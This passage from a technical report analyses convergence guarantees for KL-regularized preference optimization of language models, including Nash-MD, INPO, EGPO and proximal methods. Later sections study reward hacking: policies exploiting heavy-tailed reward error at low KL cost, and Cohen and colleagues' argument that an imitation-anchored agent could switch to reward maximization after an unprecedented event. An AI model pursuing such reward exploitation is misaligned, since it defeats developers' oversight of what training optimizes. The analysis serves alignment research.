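The mixture m_t is both the proximal center and the opponent. By the identity for geometric mixtures, the penalty (1/η) · KL(π‖m_t) penalizes divergence from both the original model, with weight τ, and π_t, with weight 1/η − τ. Mirror descent on the regularized game has the same penalty but uses π_t as the opponent.

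Playing against the mixture makes the proof short. The definition of m_t gives

KL(π*‖m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*‖π_t) + ητ · KL(π*‖μ) − ητ · KL(m_t‖μ).

The standard analysis of a mirror descent step adds η · (1/2 − P(π* ≻ m_t)) and an error of at most 2η². The win rate and the two divergences from μ then combine into η · (1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ m_t)). That quantity is never positive, because no policy beats the equilibrium on the regularized measure. The terms match only because the opponent is the same mixture that appears in the penalty. What remains is the recursion

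KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η².

With a constant step size, this bound levels off at 2η/τ. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step, using η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), and obtain

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

The first step size is 1/τ, which makes the mixture equal to μ. The first update therefore gives the fixed-anchor optimum when the reward is the win rate against the original model. Later updates correct for the change in opponent.

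At τ = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T+1). It takes 160 updates to fall to 5 nats, a bound the original model already satisfies, and about 160,000 to fall to 0.005 nats. Subtracting 1/2 from the win rates reduces the constant from 8 to 2, which cuts the 160,000 updates to 40,000. Magnetic mirror descent has a far better guarantee for the same target.

Nash-MD with a constant step size converges better than its recursion suggests. Substituting step 3 into the next step 1 shows that the mixtures follow magnetic mirror descent exactly, with step size η and coefficient τ/(1−ητ). *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* makes the related observation that Nash-MD is self-play by the mixture. If η is at most 4τ, the mixture therefore converges exponentially, but to an equilibrium with a slightly larger regularization coefficient, which is 0.104 instead of 0.1 when τ = 0.1 and η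 = 0.4. The policy converges to the best regularized response to this limiting mixture. That response is generally close to π* but not equal to it. Shrinking the step size toward zero removes the discrepancy but slows convergence.

### What a small divergence guarantees

Both theorems bound KL(π*‖π_T), which averages over responses drawn from the equilibrium π*, so responses that are very rare under π* have almost no weight. As with a fixed reward, a small divergence therefore limits the difference between their probabilities under π_T and π*, but not the ratio.

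By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is at most ε, the two policies' probabilities for any category of response differ by at most √(ε/2), which is 5 percentage points for ε = 0.005. Under this guarantee, a harmful category that the equilibrium policy produces once in a million responses could still make up 5 percent of the trained policy's responses.

Magnetic mirror descent converges exponentially, so it can guarantee a much smaller margin in a practical number of updates. Reducing the margin to one in a million requires ε = 2 × 10^−12. At τ = 0.1 and L = 1, magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to reach this after about 2,900 updates, while the Nash-MD bound requires 4 × 10^14.

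The induction that proved the separate cap of exp(1/τ) on probability ratios to μ also works for Nash-MD if training starts at μ and the updates are exact.

### MTPO and INPO

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) and Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) return to the current policy as the opponent. For a single response, both use the update

π_{t+1} ∝ μ^(ητ) · π_t^(1−ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

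This is magnetic mirror descent with the same coefficient and a step size of η/(1−ητ). The algorithms differ in the settings they cover and in what their developers prove.

MTPO extends the update to conversations of H turns in which the judge compares only complete conversations. In place of a win rate, each possible reply has a value, which is the expected final preference minus the KL penalties for the remaining turns. The comparison conversation starts from the beginning, so a reply has to lead to a better conversation overall and not just a better ending from the current turn. The theorem in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* is

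KL(π*‖π_t) ≤ 32HQ²/(τ²(t+1)),

where Q limits the size of these values and is at most the larger of 1 and 4τH · log(1/μ_min). Here μ_min is the smallest nonzero probability that the original model gives to any reply. This makes the bound very weak for text. With one turn, τ = 0.1 and a least likely reply of probability 10^−100, the numerator divided by τ² is about 27 million, compared with 800 for Nash-MD. The benefit of MTPO's theorem is that it covers several turns and an unpredictable conversation partner.

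For INPO, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prove

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T+1)), with C = max(Bτ, 1),

on the assumption that |log(π_t(y)/μ(y))| never exceeds B. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that nobody has verified this assumption and that doing so is not straightforward. For exact updates from μ, the induction for changing rewards does verify it, with B = 1/τ. C is then 1, and the bound holds with no further assumption. The objection still applies to neural networks, whose approximation errors can push individual log ratios past this limit.

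For a single response, the exponential rate for magnetic mirror descent is stronger than either of these bounds. INPO's more distinctive contribution is a way to train toward the update without calculating win rates. The exact update fixes the difference in log probability between any two responses, and the unknown normalizing constant cancels from that difference. INPO draws pairs of responses from π_t, asks the judge which is better, and fits the policy by least squares. In the notation used here, the fit takes the winner's log probability minus the loser's, subtracts ητ times the same difference under μ and (1−ητ) times the difference under π_t, and uses η/2 as the target for the result. Zhang and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the unique best fit is π_{t+1}.

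### EGPO

Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) reduces the error from outdated win rates by looking one step ahead. It first makes a provisional update against π_t. It then returns to π_t and repeats the update, using win rates against the provisional policy:

π_{t+1} ∝ μ^(ητ) · π_t^(1−ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2})).

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that leans toward rock first makes a provisional move toward paper, and the real update takes this move into account. Near the equilibrium, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one for any η below 3.46, even with τ = 0. The step size therefore does not have to shrink with τ.

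Zhou and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T · KL(π*‖μ)

if η is at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. For a fixed N, the number of updates grows only as 1/τ. With three responses, a thousandfold reduction takes about 490 updates at τ = 0.1 and 4,800 at τ = 0.01. The corresponding figures for magnetic mirror descent with L = 1/2 are 180 and 17,000, so EGPO has the better guarantee only when τ is small. Each EGPO update also needs two sets of win rates.

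The dependence on N makes the theorem almost useless for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token responses, so the permitted step size is about 2 × 10^−10. The theorem for magnetic mirror descent has no dependence on N.

### Nash Prox

The theorems so far apply only to policies in which each response has its own adjustable probability. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study policies controlled by shared parameters, as in a neural network, and trained by gradient steps. They first prove that self-play with only the fixed penalty converges if the penalty's coefficient is large enough relative to how quickly the model's output can change with its parameters and how reliably its gradient reveals a remaining shortfall. They do not know whether this condition is necessary or an artifact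 of the proof.

Adding a proximal term removes the condition. Their *proximal point* method works in outer steps. Outer step k finds the equilibrium of a game that has both the penalty toward μ and a penalty toward the last outer policy, π_k. The new policy is therefore in equilibrium with itself and not a response to an old opponent. In the identity for magnetic mirror descent, this makes S zero, so exact outer steps converge at the rate 1/(1+ητ) for any η. Tiapkin and colleagues prove a version that tolerates inexact solutions:

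KL(π*‖π_k) ≤ (1 + ητ/2)^(−k) · KL(π*‖μ) + 2e/τ²,

where e measures how far each outer solution is from satisfying its equilibrium condition.

The computation shifts to solving the inner game, which has a total regularization of τ + 1/η. At τ = 0.1 and η = 10, 17 exact outer steps give a thousandfold reduction, but each requires solving a game with a coefficient of 0.2. A smaller η makes each inner game easier but increases the number of outer steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the complete method needs gradient steps proportional to 1/ε and comparisons proportional to 1/ε² to bring the shortfall on the regularized game below ε. These figures are for a single prompt with a separate parameter for each response. For many prompts with shared parameters, they rise to 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴.

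These results require the gradient to be large whenever the policy is far from equilibrium, up to an approximation error. Tiapkin and colleagues verify this condition for tables of probabilities and for a restricted class of parameterized models, but not for a transformer. Their practical algorithm, Nash Prox, also differs from the method in the theorem because it only approximates the outer steps. It uses a slowly moving average of the model's recent parameters as the proximal center, while the original model stays fixed.

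The table compares the guarantees for exact updates. The last column gives the number of updates needed to reduce the bound from 5 to 0.005 nats at τ = 0.1.

| Algorithm | Bound on KL from π* to the latest policy | Main condition | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | (1+ητ)^(−t) · KL(π*‖μ) | η ≤ τ/L² | 700 with L = 1 |
| Nash-MD | 8/(τ²(T+1)) | shrinking step size | 160,000 |
| MTPO | 32HQ²/(τ²(t+1)) | shrinking step size; Q depends on μ_min | at least 640,000 |
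| INPO | 32C²/(τ²(T+1)) | shrinking step size; bounded log ratios | 640,000 with C = 1 |
| EGPO | (1−ητ)^T · KL(π*‖μ) | η ≤ 1/(τ+2N+1) | 490 with N = 3; 138,000 with N = 1,000 |
| Proximal point | (1+ητ/2)^(−k) · KL(π*‖μ) | each outer step solves a game | 17 outer steps with η = 10 |

### When the proximal term is unnecessary

Setting η to infinity removes the proximal term. Each update then jumps to the best regularized response to the current opponent. Finding that response is an ordinary fixed-anchor problem with the opponent frozen. Whether the updates converge depends on how much the ranking of responses changes with the opponent.

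*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) measures this by approximating the preference for y over x as f(y) + g(x). If the approximation is exact, changing the opponent raises or lowers every response's win rate by the same amount. The game then has a fixed reward, and one best response solves it. Let ℓ be the largest error in the best such approximation of the win rates. Koriyama and Liang prove that each best response multiplies the remaining error (the largest difference in probability for any set of responses) by at most ℓ/τ. The proximal term is therefore unnecessary if τ is greater than ℓ.

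Win rates differ from 1/2 by at most 1/2, so ℓ is never above 1/2 and any τ above 1/2 is sufficient. Such a strong penalty allows very little training, but ℓ can be much smaller. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the log odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. The response with the higher reward then wins 73 percent of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 88 percent when they differ by 2, but ℓ is 0.027. At τ = 0.1, six successive best responses reduce the error more than a thousandfold without a proximal term.

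With cyclic preferences, however, repeated best responses can diverge. In rock-paper-scissors, where ℓ is 1/2, a best response at τ = 0.1 multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by 2.9. The true threshold in this game is τ = 0.29, so the condition τ > ℓ is stricter than necessary by a factor of less than 2. For general preferences, Koriyama and Liang say that, to their knowledge, exponential convergence of the latest policy requires a proximal term.

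They also prove convergence with the proximal term, for an algorithm in which one player gives a best response and the other takes a two-term step. In the notation used here, the step size can be as large as τ/ℓ², with ℓ in place of L. The identity for magnetic mirror descent gives the same improvement for self-play, because a fixed advantage for some responses cancels out of the bound on S. Nearly transitive preferences therefore permit larger steps, but a developer has to know ℓ to choose them. Koriyama and Liang show that the developer can estimate ℓ by searching over triples of responses. For each triple, the developer adds the three margins P − 1/2 around the cycle, and ℓ lies between one third of the largest absolute total and that total.

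The neural-network version of MTPO drops the proximal term for simplicity. Its developers argue that the penalty toward μ already stabilizes training, but they expect that restoring the proximal term would help. Koriyama and Liang's theorem supports the argument only when τ is large compared with the cyclic part of the preferences. However, the theorem concerns full best responses, while MTPO's implementation takes small gradient steps, which limit each move differently from a proximal term.

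### Moving the magnet

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO, 2024) applies magnetic mirror descent to language models, but it aims for the equilibrium of the game without a penalty. It periodically replaces the magnet with the current policy. Each stage converges to a regularized equilibrium around the latest magnet, and the sequence of stages approaches the unregularized equilibrium. According to Zhou and colleagues, MPO converges exponentially within a stage, but its convergence to the unregularized equilibrium is guaranteed only eventually, without a rate. COMAL, a related method that Tiapkin and colleagues contrast with their own, also solves a regularized game and then moves its reference to the solution.

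With these reference resets, the 1/(2τ) limit on divergence applies to each stage separately, measured from that stage's magnet. After K stages, the cap on probability ratios has grown from exp(1/τ) to exp(K/τ).

Suppose the original model gives response B 1 percent of the time and response A otherwise, and the judge prefers B to A in 60 percent of comparisons. With τ = 0.1 and a fixed magnet, the equilibrium gives B 2.7 percent of the time. If the developer resets the magnet after each stage, B rises to 60 percent after five stages and 99.6 percent after ten. The policy after ten stages beats the original model in about 60 percent of comparisons, but its regularized score against that model, using the original μ, is only 0.14, where 0.5 is a tie.

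Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO can approximate the unregularized equilibrium without resets if τ is very small and μ is uniform. The magnet then stays fixed, but it is a uniform distribution over all possible text, so regularizing toward it does not keep the policy close to the original language model.

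## Proofs under error, noise and a wrong reward

Training never brings a neural network exactly to the target of an update, and the rewards behind each update are estimates. A two-term design keeps a weaker form of its guarantees if every error is small for every response, including responses that training never samples, but this is hard to ensure. The fixed-anchor objective also gives only limited protection against a wrong reward, which is a separate problem, and a two-term design has the same limits because it has the same target. As before, derivations without a named source are original to this report.

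### How errors accumulate

The *log odds* of two responses are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose each update misses its target log odds by at most ε for every pair of responses. (Errors of ε in the separate log-probabilities can add up to 2ε in the log odds.) The two-term update divides the previous policy's log odds by 1+ητ, and it shrinks the errors they contain by the same factor. The latest error counts in full, the one before it counts 1/(1+ητ) as much, and so on. With rewards that do not depend on the policy, the total distance from the exact path is at most

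ε · (1 + 1/(1+ητ) + 1/(1+ητ)² + …) = ε(1+ητ)/(ητ).

At ητ = 0.01, this is 101ε. With the proximal term alone, old errors don't shrink, so the total can reach tε after t updates, or 1,000ε after 1,000 updates.

In a preference game an error also changes later win rates, so this comparison with the exact path fails. The cap on probability ratios survives even there, in a looser form. Adding ε to each step of the earlier induction gives

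π_t(y)/μ(y) ≤ exp( R/τ + ε(1+ητ)/(ητ) ).

With ητ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05 (an error of about 5 percent in relative probability per update), the cap is 156 times looser than the exact one.

A developer who solves the fixed-anchor objective once, to an accuracy of ε in log odds, ends with an error of ε. Assuming the same ε for each small step somewhat favors the single solution, because one long move is presumably harder to get right than one short one. But the single solution still avoids carrying errors from one step to the next. *The Hidden Cost of Approximation in Online Mirror Descent* (Schlisselberg, Sherman and colleagues, 2025) compares mirror descent with follow-the-regularized-leader, which uses the same fixed regularizer in every round and solves again for the sum of all past losses. The two methods can produce identical policies when every solution is exact. When solutions are approximate,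 mirror descent carries each error into the next round, while follow-the-regularized-leader starts afresh.

### Responses that training never samples

An optimizer can usually control its shortfall on each update's objective, but bounding that shortfall is a much weaker condition than a uniform ε. Suppose one response has a small probability p and is the only one with a reward of 1. An exact proximal step multiplies its odds by e^η. Leaving the policy unchanged lowers the update's objective (multiplied through by η) by only about p · (e^η − 1 − η) relative to the exact step. At η = 0.1, this shortfall is below one millionth if p is below about 1 in 5,000. An optimizer accurate to one millionth could therefore leave the best response's probability unchanged at every update, missing the target log odds by 0.1 each time.

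Schlisselberg and colleagues use this mechanism to prove that mirror descent with KL divergence is sensitive to small errors in each update. If an adversary chooses the losses, a shortfall of about 4η · e^(−ηT/3) per update over T updates is enough to keep the average loss a constant amount above that of the best fixed policy. If the losses are instead independent draws from one distribution and every policy is allowed, the requirement is milder, and a shortfall proportional to 1/(N²T⁴) is small enough, where N is the number of responses. For text, N is so large that even this permitted shortfall is tiny.

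These theorems concern only the proximal term. The adversary first drives a response's probability down to about e^(−ηT). A fixed anchor would interfere with this, because exact two-term updates never reduce a probability below e^(−R/τ) times its original value. When τ is small, however, this lower bound is extremely low.

A small shortfall on the fixed-anchor objective can hide errors in the final policy in the same way, because the shortfall, τ · KL(π‖π*), averages over responses drawn from π. If π* gives some response 5 percent of the time and π never gives it, the divergence can be only 0.05 nats, although the error in that response's log-probability is infinite.

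Sampling makes a uniform ε even less realistic. A response with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. If it never appears, its final probability depends on how the network generalizes from other responses. Training usually estimates both KL penalties from samples too, so neither penalty corrects that probability directly. The looser cap above is mathematically valid, but ordinary training does not check its premise for the rare responses the cap is supposed to control.

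### Random errors partly cancel

The 101ε figure assumes that every error pushes in the same direction. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of ε add up to a standard deviation of only 7.1ε at ητ = 0.01. With the proximal term alone, the standard deviation of the sum is ε√t after t steps.

Small proximal steps can also reduce the effect of noise in the rewards. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) studies approximate value iteration, which repeatedly re-estimates the long-term value of each action. It shows that a KL penalty implicitly averages the successive estimates, so their errors average out instead of accumulating. Its performance bound grows linearly with the length of the task, while earlier bounds grew quadratically.

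A similar average appears in the two-term update, whose policy after t updates is the fixed-anchor optimum for a weighted average of past rewards. Suppose each estimate of the difference between two responses' rewards has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Solving the fixed-anchor objective once, from one estimate, gives log odds with noise σ/τ. Under the two-term update the noise settles at

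σ · √( η / (τ(2+ητ)) ).

At ητ = 0.01 this is 7 percent of the noise in the single solution, as if training had averaged 201 estimates. With a fixed reward, a developer could get the same result by collecting 201 estimates first and solving once. This isn't possible in a preference game, because the relevant win rates depend on policies that do not exist yet.

Smaller steps average reward noise over more updates, but they also let more optimization error build up if the error in each update does not shrink with η. The total is roughly the error per update multiplied by 1/(ητ). No step size removes a constant bias. If the reward model always overrates one response by b relative to another, their log odds end up wrong by b/τ.

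The fixed anchor also limits the loss from errors in the estimated rewards. If those errors span a range of s, the policy that is optimal for the estimated reward falls short on the true objective by at most s²/(8τ), by the same variance argument that bounded KL(π*‖μ). At s = τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.0125, while choosing the highest-scoring response with no penalty could lose the full 0.1. Since estimation error typically falls as 1/√n with n observations, the bound shrinks as 1/n.

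In *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, Chen and Zhang (2026) prove such a 1/n rate for a two-term method that learns from a fixed dataset. The proof applies to games in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing policy, up to an error α that also enters the final guarantee. This error can be zero in a preference game with no cyclic component, but not in rock-paper-scissors. The data must also cover every allowed change of policy by one player while the others follow the reference. If all policies are allowed, the constant in this coverage condition is at least the number of possible responses, so for text the theorem needs a much narrower set of policies.

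### Learning from sampled comparisons

The convergence theorems for preference games assume that the algorithm knows the win rate of every response. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, ask what happens when it must learn them by sampling responses and asking a judge to compare them. Their main negative result concerns the two-term method INPO. They construct a game in which INPO, with n samples per round, stays a constant amount away from equilibrium for T rounds with probability at least 1−δ, whenever

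4n(T+1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ)).

For δ = 0.05, the result covers runs of up to about 3,400 samples at τ = 0.02 and 900 million at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1 it covers none, because no run satisfies the inequality.

At small τ, the equilibrium can rely on responses that the original model almost never gives. Exact updates make such a response more common because they use its win rate from the start. INPO samples from its current policy, so it may never get evidence that the response is good. The proximal term does not help, and smaller steps may keep sampling near the original model for longer.

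Nan and colleagues prove that deliberate exploration removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ. Their algorithm, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a term that rewards the new policy for keeping its own recent samples likely, which holds it closer to the previous policy. A separate explorer policy then samples responses where the data so far leave the most room for disagreement about the current policy. Total regret, the accumulated distance from equilibrium, grows at most in proportion to √T, multiplied by powers of 1/τ and a measure of how hard the game is to explore.

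The theorem assumes a finite set of policies that contains nearly every mirror descent target and has bounded log ratios. The batch size in round t grows as t³, so round 100 needs on the order of a million samples, and finding the explorer is a difficult optimization problem. Nan and colleagues also give a variant whose regret grows only as log T, using the same quadratic effect of KL regularization on estimation errors. That variant requires a subroutine that solves the estimated game.

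### Sensitivity to the starting point

Two teams that repeat the same supervised fine-tuning will get slightly different original models. Vansover-Hager, Schliserman and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror Descent Beyond Euclidean Stability*, ask how far apart the trained policies can end up. For mirror descent with KL divergence, they prove that some fixed reward makes a starting difference of ε grow to at least

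(1/5) · min(1, ε · e^(ηT), ε/p),

where p is the smallest probability under the starting policy and differences are total absolute differences in probability. With at least 1/ε possible responses, the last term never matters, so the exponential growth can occur from any starting policy.

The closed-form path shows why a small difference between original models can grow large under the proximal term alone. Suppose one original model gives the best response with probability one in a million and another gives it with probability two in a million. If that response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the proximal term multiplies both odds by exp(ηt). The ratio between the odds stays at 2, but at ηt = 12 the probabilities are 14 and 25 percent, so the gap between them has grown from one in a million to 11 percentage points.

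Anchoring each run to its own starting point limits this growth but does not eliminate it. At τ = 0.1 the odds can rise by at most a factor of e^10, so the two runs end at 2.2 and 4.2 percent. This agrees with the lower bound that Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove for the design, in which the exponent stops growing at about 0.63/τ. If both runs instead use the same anchor, they have the same target, and the gap between their log odds shrinks by a factor of 1+ητ per update. With the first model as the anchor, both runs approach 2.2 percent.

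For an anchor that does not depend on the starting point, Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that the final difference falls at least as fast as 1/T for a broad class of smooth, convex problems, where T is the number of updates. Their theorem sets the anchor's strength, τ, to 8L · log(T)/T, where L measures how quickly the gradient of the objective changes. With L = 1, that is 0.055 for a thousand updates and 0.0009 for a hundred thousand. This anchor is meant to steady the path to the *unregularized* optimum, and it is weaker in longer training runs. Even at 0.055, with rewards between 0 and 1, it caps probability ratios only at about 70 million, so it offers almost no protection against a faulty reward. A developer who wants both a steadier path and protection against a faulty reward has to hold τ constant as T grows.

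Language-model training normally starts from the model it uses as the anchor, as Vansover-Hager and colleagues point out, so their weaker result applies. The sensitivity in that result comes from the fixed-anchor objective, not from the two-term update. Solving the objective exactly in one step would give the same 2.2 and 4.2 percent, because a different original model defines a different target. The stronger result would apply to teams that start from different checkpoints but regularize toward a shared one.

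All the lower bounds describe the worst case, with a disturbance and a reward chosen to match each other. They also do not cover the use of clipping in place of the KL terms, which is common in practice.

### Rewards with extreme errors

The guarantees so far bound how far the policy moves or how well it scores on the given reward. Whether that leads to good behavior depends on how the reward is wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. They show that the outcome depends on the tails of V and X under the original model. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x.

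If the reward U is heavy-tailed under the original model μ, then provably some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from μ as close to zero as one likes. The construction raises the total probability of responses with reward above a threshold t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average reward. Suppose a response from μ has reward above t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10. The KL divergence is then about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000, with a gain in average reward of roughly 10 or more in both cases. At the higher threshold, the policy responds as μ would except about once in 100,000 times, when it produces a response with reward above 1,000,000. If the heavy tail comes from error in the reward and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy may be no more useful than μ.

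When the reward is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(wr) under μ is infinite for every positive w, so the formula for π* has no finite normalizing constant. Adding a proximal term does not fix this, because the formula for a single two-term update has no finite normalizing constant either, however small the step.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward, which the earlier bounds already require, prevents the catastrophe. They add that clipping rewards to a finite range can introduce error where real payoffs are heavy-tailed, as in trading, because the clipped reward no longer reflects the full size of the largest gains and losses. They also say that their low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so the training process determines whether a model ends up in that family.

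Under their favorable theorem, true utility rises without limit as the penalty weakens if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V is unbounded. In the fixed-anchor formula, exp(U/τ) = exp(V/τ) · exp(X/τ), so under independence the optimal policy has the same distribution of true utility as if the reward had been V alone. This argument requires tails thin enough for π* to exist at every τ, as with normal distributions. An exponential tail counts as light under their definition, but with such a tail the objective has no optimum once τ is small. Where π* exists, the two-term update reaches it, so the result carries over.

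Independence is the weak assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. They give an example in which true utility V has a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero for every value of V, but is nonzero only when V lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high reward then picks responses from inside that range. They state that average true utility tends to 0, but direct calculation gives a limit of 1. In either case, true utility stops improving, even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed.

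Their measurements of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with light tails. An adversarial search on the larger one found no response with a reward extreme enough to exploit while staying close to the original model. A policy that gave the best of these responses 1 percent of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, so it cannot rule out worse cases.

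### When the original model is only an imitation

The fixed anchor protects against harm only as far as the original model can be trusted. That model is usually an imitation of people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that a policy can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people. Suppose the demonstrators never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million because its data cannot rule the action out. A policy that copies the imitator exactly then has infinite divergence from the demonstrators, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero. Training may make the action up to exp(R/τ) times as common as it is in the imitation.

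The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that keeps every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and gives shorter programs more weight. One hypothesis is that people behave as observed until some event that has never happened, and pursue maximum reward afterwards. No past data can refute this hypothesis, so its weight depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event, the reward and a few other quantities. If a policy acts on the hypothesis after the event, its KL divergence from the imitator increases once, by roughly that program length, and it can then get nearly the maximum reward for the rest of its operation. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and they prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

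The paper acknowledges that real language models are not ideal imitators. In a test with Mixtral, however, an agent with a KL budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation used much of it early to switch to saying nothing, and staying silent then added little KL. The average KL per token can therefore be small despite a lasting change in behavior.

This theorem, like the one about heavy tails, concerns which policies exist near μ, whatever algorithm finds them, so both apply to a two-term design with the same original model and reward. The proximal term may slow a switch to bad behavior, but after the switch the proximal center moves to the new policy and the proximal penalty disappears. Only the fixed penalty remains, and by the theorem it can be small.

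Cohen and colleagues propose a different anchor, a *pessimistic* imitator that considers every model of the demonstrators that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. With high probability, this never exceeds the demonstrators' probability, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is also a limit relative to the demonstrators. The imitator's action probabilities add up to less than 1, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. If asking for help earns a reward of 0, it acts as one more response in the fixed-anchor formula, and the cap of exp(R/τ) then applies relative to the demonstrators. A two-term update could use this anchor without any other change, but computing it exactly is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.

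## Proofs about training speed with a fixed target

A fixed target can be correct and still take impractically long to reach. The strongest theoretical argument for moving the regularization target comes from Huang and colleagues, who prove that gradient ascent with a fixed KL penalty can need exponentially many steps where repeated reference resets need only polynomially many. The slowness comes from the gradient method, and a two-term update can avoid it. The fixed target itself reduces the final reward. In this section, ε is the shortfall in expected reward that a developer will accept, and derivations without a named source are original to this report.

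### Response coverage

Huang and colleagues start from the idea that reward training should amplify what the original model can already do. Let p be the probability that a policy gives a highest-reward response to a prompt. It takes 1/p samples on average to get one. *Response coverage*, C, is the average of 1/p over prompts, so lower is better.

The simplest alternative to training is to draw N responses and keep the one with the highest reward, and coverage determines how large N must be. If the original model gives the best response one time in six, 51 samples will all miss it on fewer than one prompt in 10,000. Huang and colleagues call a training algorithm *coverage-preserving* if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows only polynomially with the original model's coverage, 1/ε and the complexity of the policy class.

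### How coverage collapses

Their negative result concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which repeatedly moves the model's parameters a small distance in the direction that increases the objective. The result covers the fixed-anchor objective with any coefficient τ, including zero. The gradients are exact and every response has its own parameter, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses affects the result.

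The example has one prompt and three kinds of response. The original model gives the best response, with reward 1, a sixth of the time. It gives a near-best response, with reward 1 − 3ε, a third of the time. The remaining half is spread evenly over about 1/ε worthless responses with reward 0. If the learning rate is at most 0.2 and the policy eventually stays within ε of the maximum reward, then at some earlier step the best response's probability was below 7 · exp(−1/(4√ε)). At a learning rate of 0.2, the number of steps is at least

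exp(1/(4√ε)) / (126√ε).

Earlier lower bounds of this kind became large only when the original model rarely gave the best response. Here the original model often gives the best response, but training makes that response rare while the expected reward rises.

This happens because a gradient step changes a response's score (the logarithm of its unnormalized probability) in proportion to the response's current probability. At first, both good responses are far better than average, but the near-best one is twice as common, so its score rises about twice as fast and it crowds out the best one. Without a penalty, the trend reverses only when the best response is about 1/(6ε) times as common as all the worthless ones together. At the start, it is a third as common as they are.

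| Accepted shortfall ε | Largest usable τ | Best response falls below | Fewest gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | no useful limit | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0022 | 0.26 percent | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00022 | 1 in 10 billion | 57 billion |

The theorem therefore matters only for very demanding targets and very weak penalties. At τ = 0.03 it gives no useful bound. The reward at stake is also small. At ε = 0.0001, the example's equations put the policy within 0.0006 of the maximum after roughly 17,000 steps, and the remaining billions of steps recover almost nothing. A more serious problem than the lost reward is that the probability of the best response has by then fallen from 17 percent to about 0.02 percent. A real training run has to sample a response to learn from it, and it would seldom sample this one.

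### Why a weak penalty acts too late

A strong enough penalty toward the original model would protect a response that the original model gives often, but it would also make the required reward unreachable. At the fixed-anchor optimum, the near-best response is 2 · exp(−3ε/τ) times as common as the best one. Huang and colleagues show that staying within ε of the maximum reward requires the penalty strength τ to be at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε.

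A penalty that weak has little effect until the best response has already become much rarer. If that response has become k times rarer relative to the near-best one, the penalty adds τ · log k to its advantage in reward, or about 0.0015 for a thousandfold decline at ε = 0.0001. By then, the response's probability, which determines how fast its score can change, has fallen roughly in proportion to k. The penalty still seems to help, because the lower bound without it is far larger, with an exponent of 1/(16ε) instead of 1/(4√ε).

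An older theorem appears to conflict with this result. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that policy gradient with entropy regularization, which amounts to a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution, converges exponentially fast to its regularized optimum. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates the theorem, including its condition that the optimal action's probability stays above a positive floor throughout training. The guaranteed rate depends on that floor, which coverage collapse can make exponentially small.

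Huang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent converges to the fixed-anchor optimum in their example when τ is at most 5. Each step multiplies the largest error in log odds by at most 1 − (learning rate) · τ · (floor). With a learning rate of 0.2, τ = 0.0002 and a floor of one in ten billion, that factor is only 4 × 10^−15 below 1. The policy still converges to the optimum, but the proof no longer guarantees that it does so in a practical amount of time.

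### Repeated resets

Huang and colleagues propose *approximate policy mirror descent* as a remedy. Each round resets the reference to the latest policy, π_t, and approximates one proximal-only update with an inner loop of gradient steps. Because the reference moves, the penalty can be strong without limiting the final reward. A strong penalty keeps the inner loop's policies close to both π_t and the round's target, so the best response stays common enough to learn from.

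The main theorem shows that approximate rounds converge almost as fast as exact mirror descent. If each of T rounds ends within

1/(64 · C · T² · log(eT))

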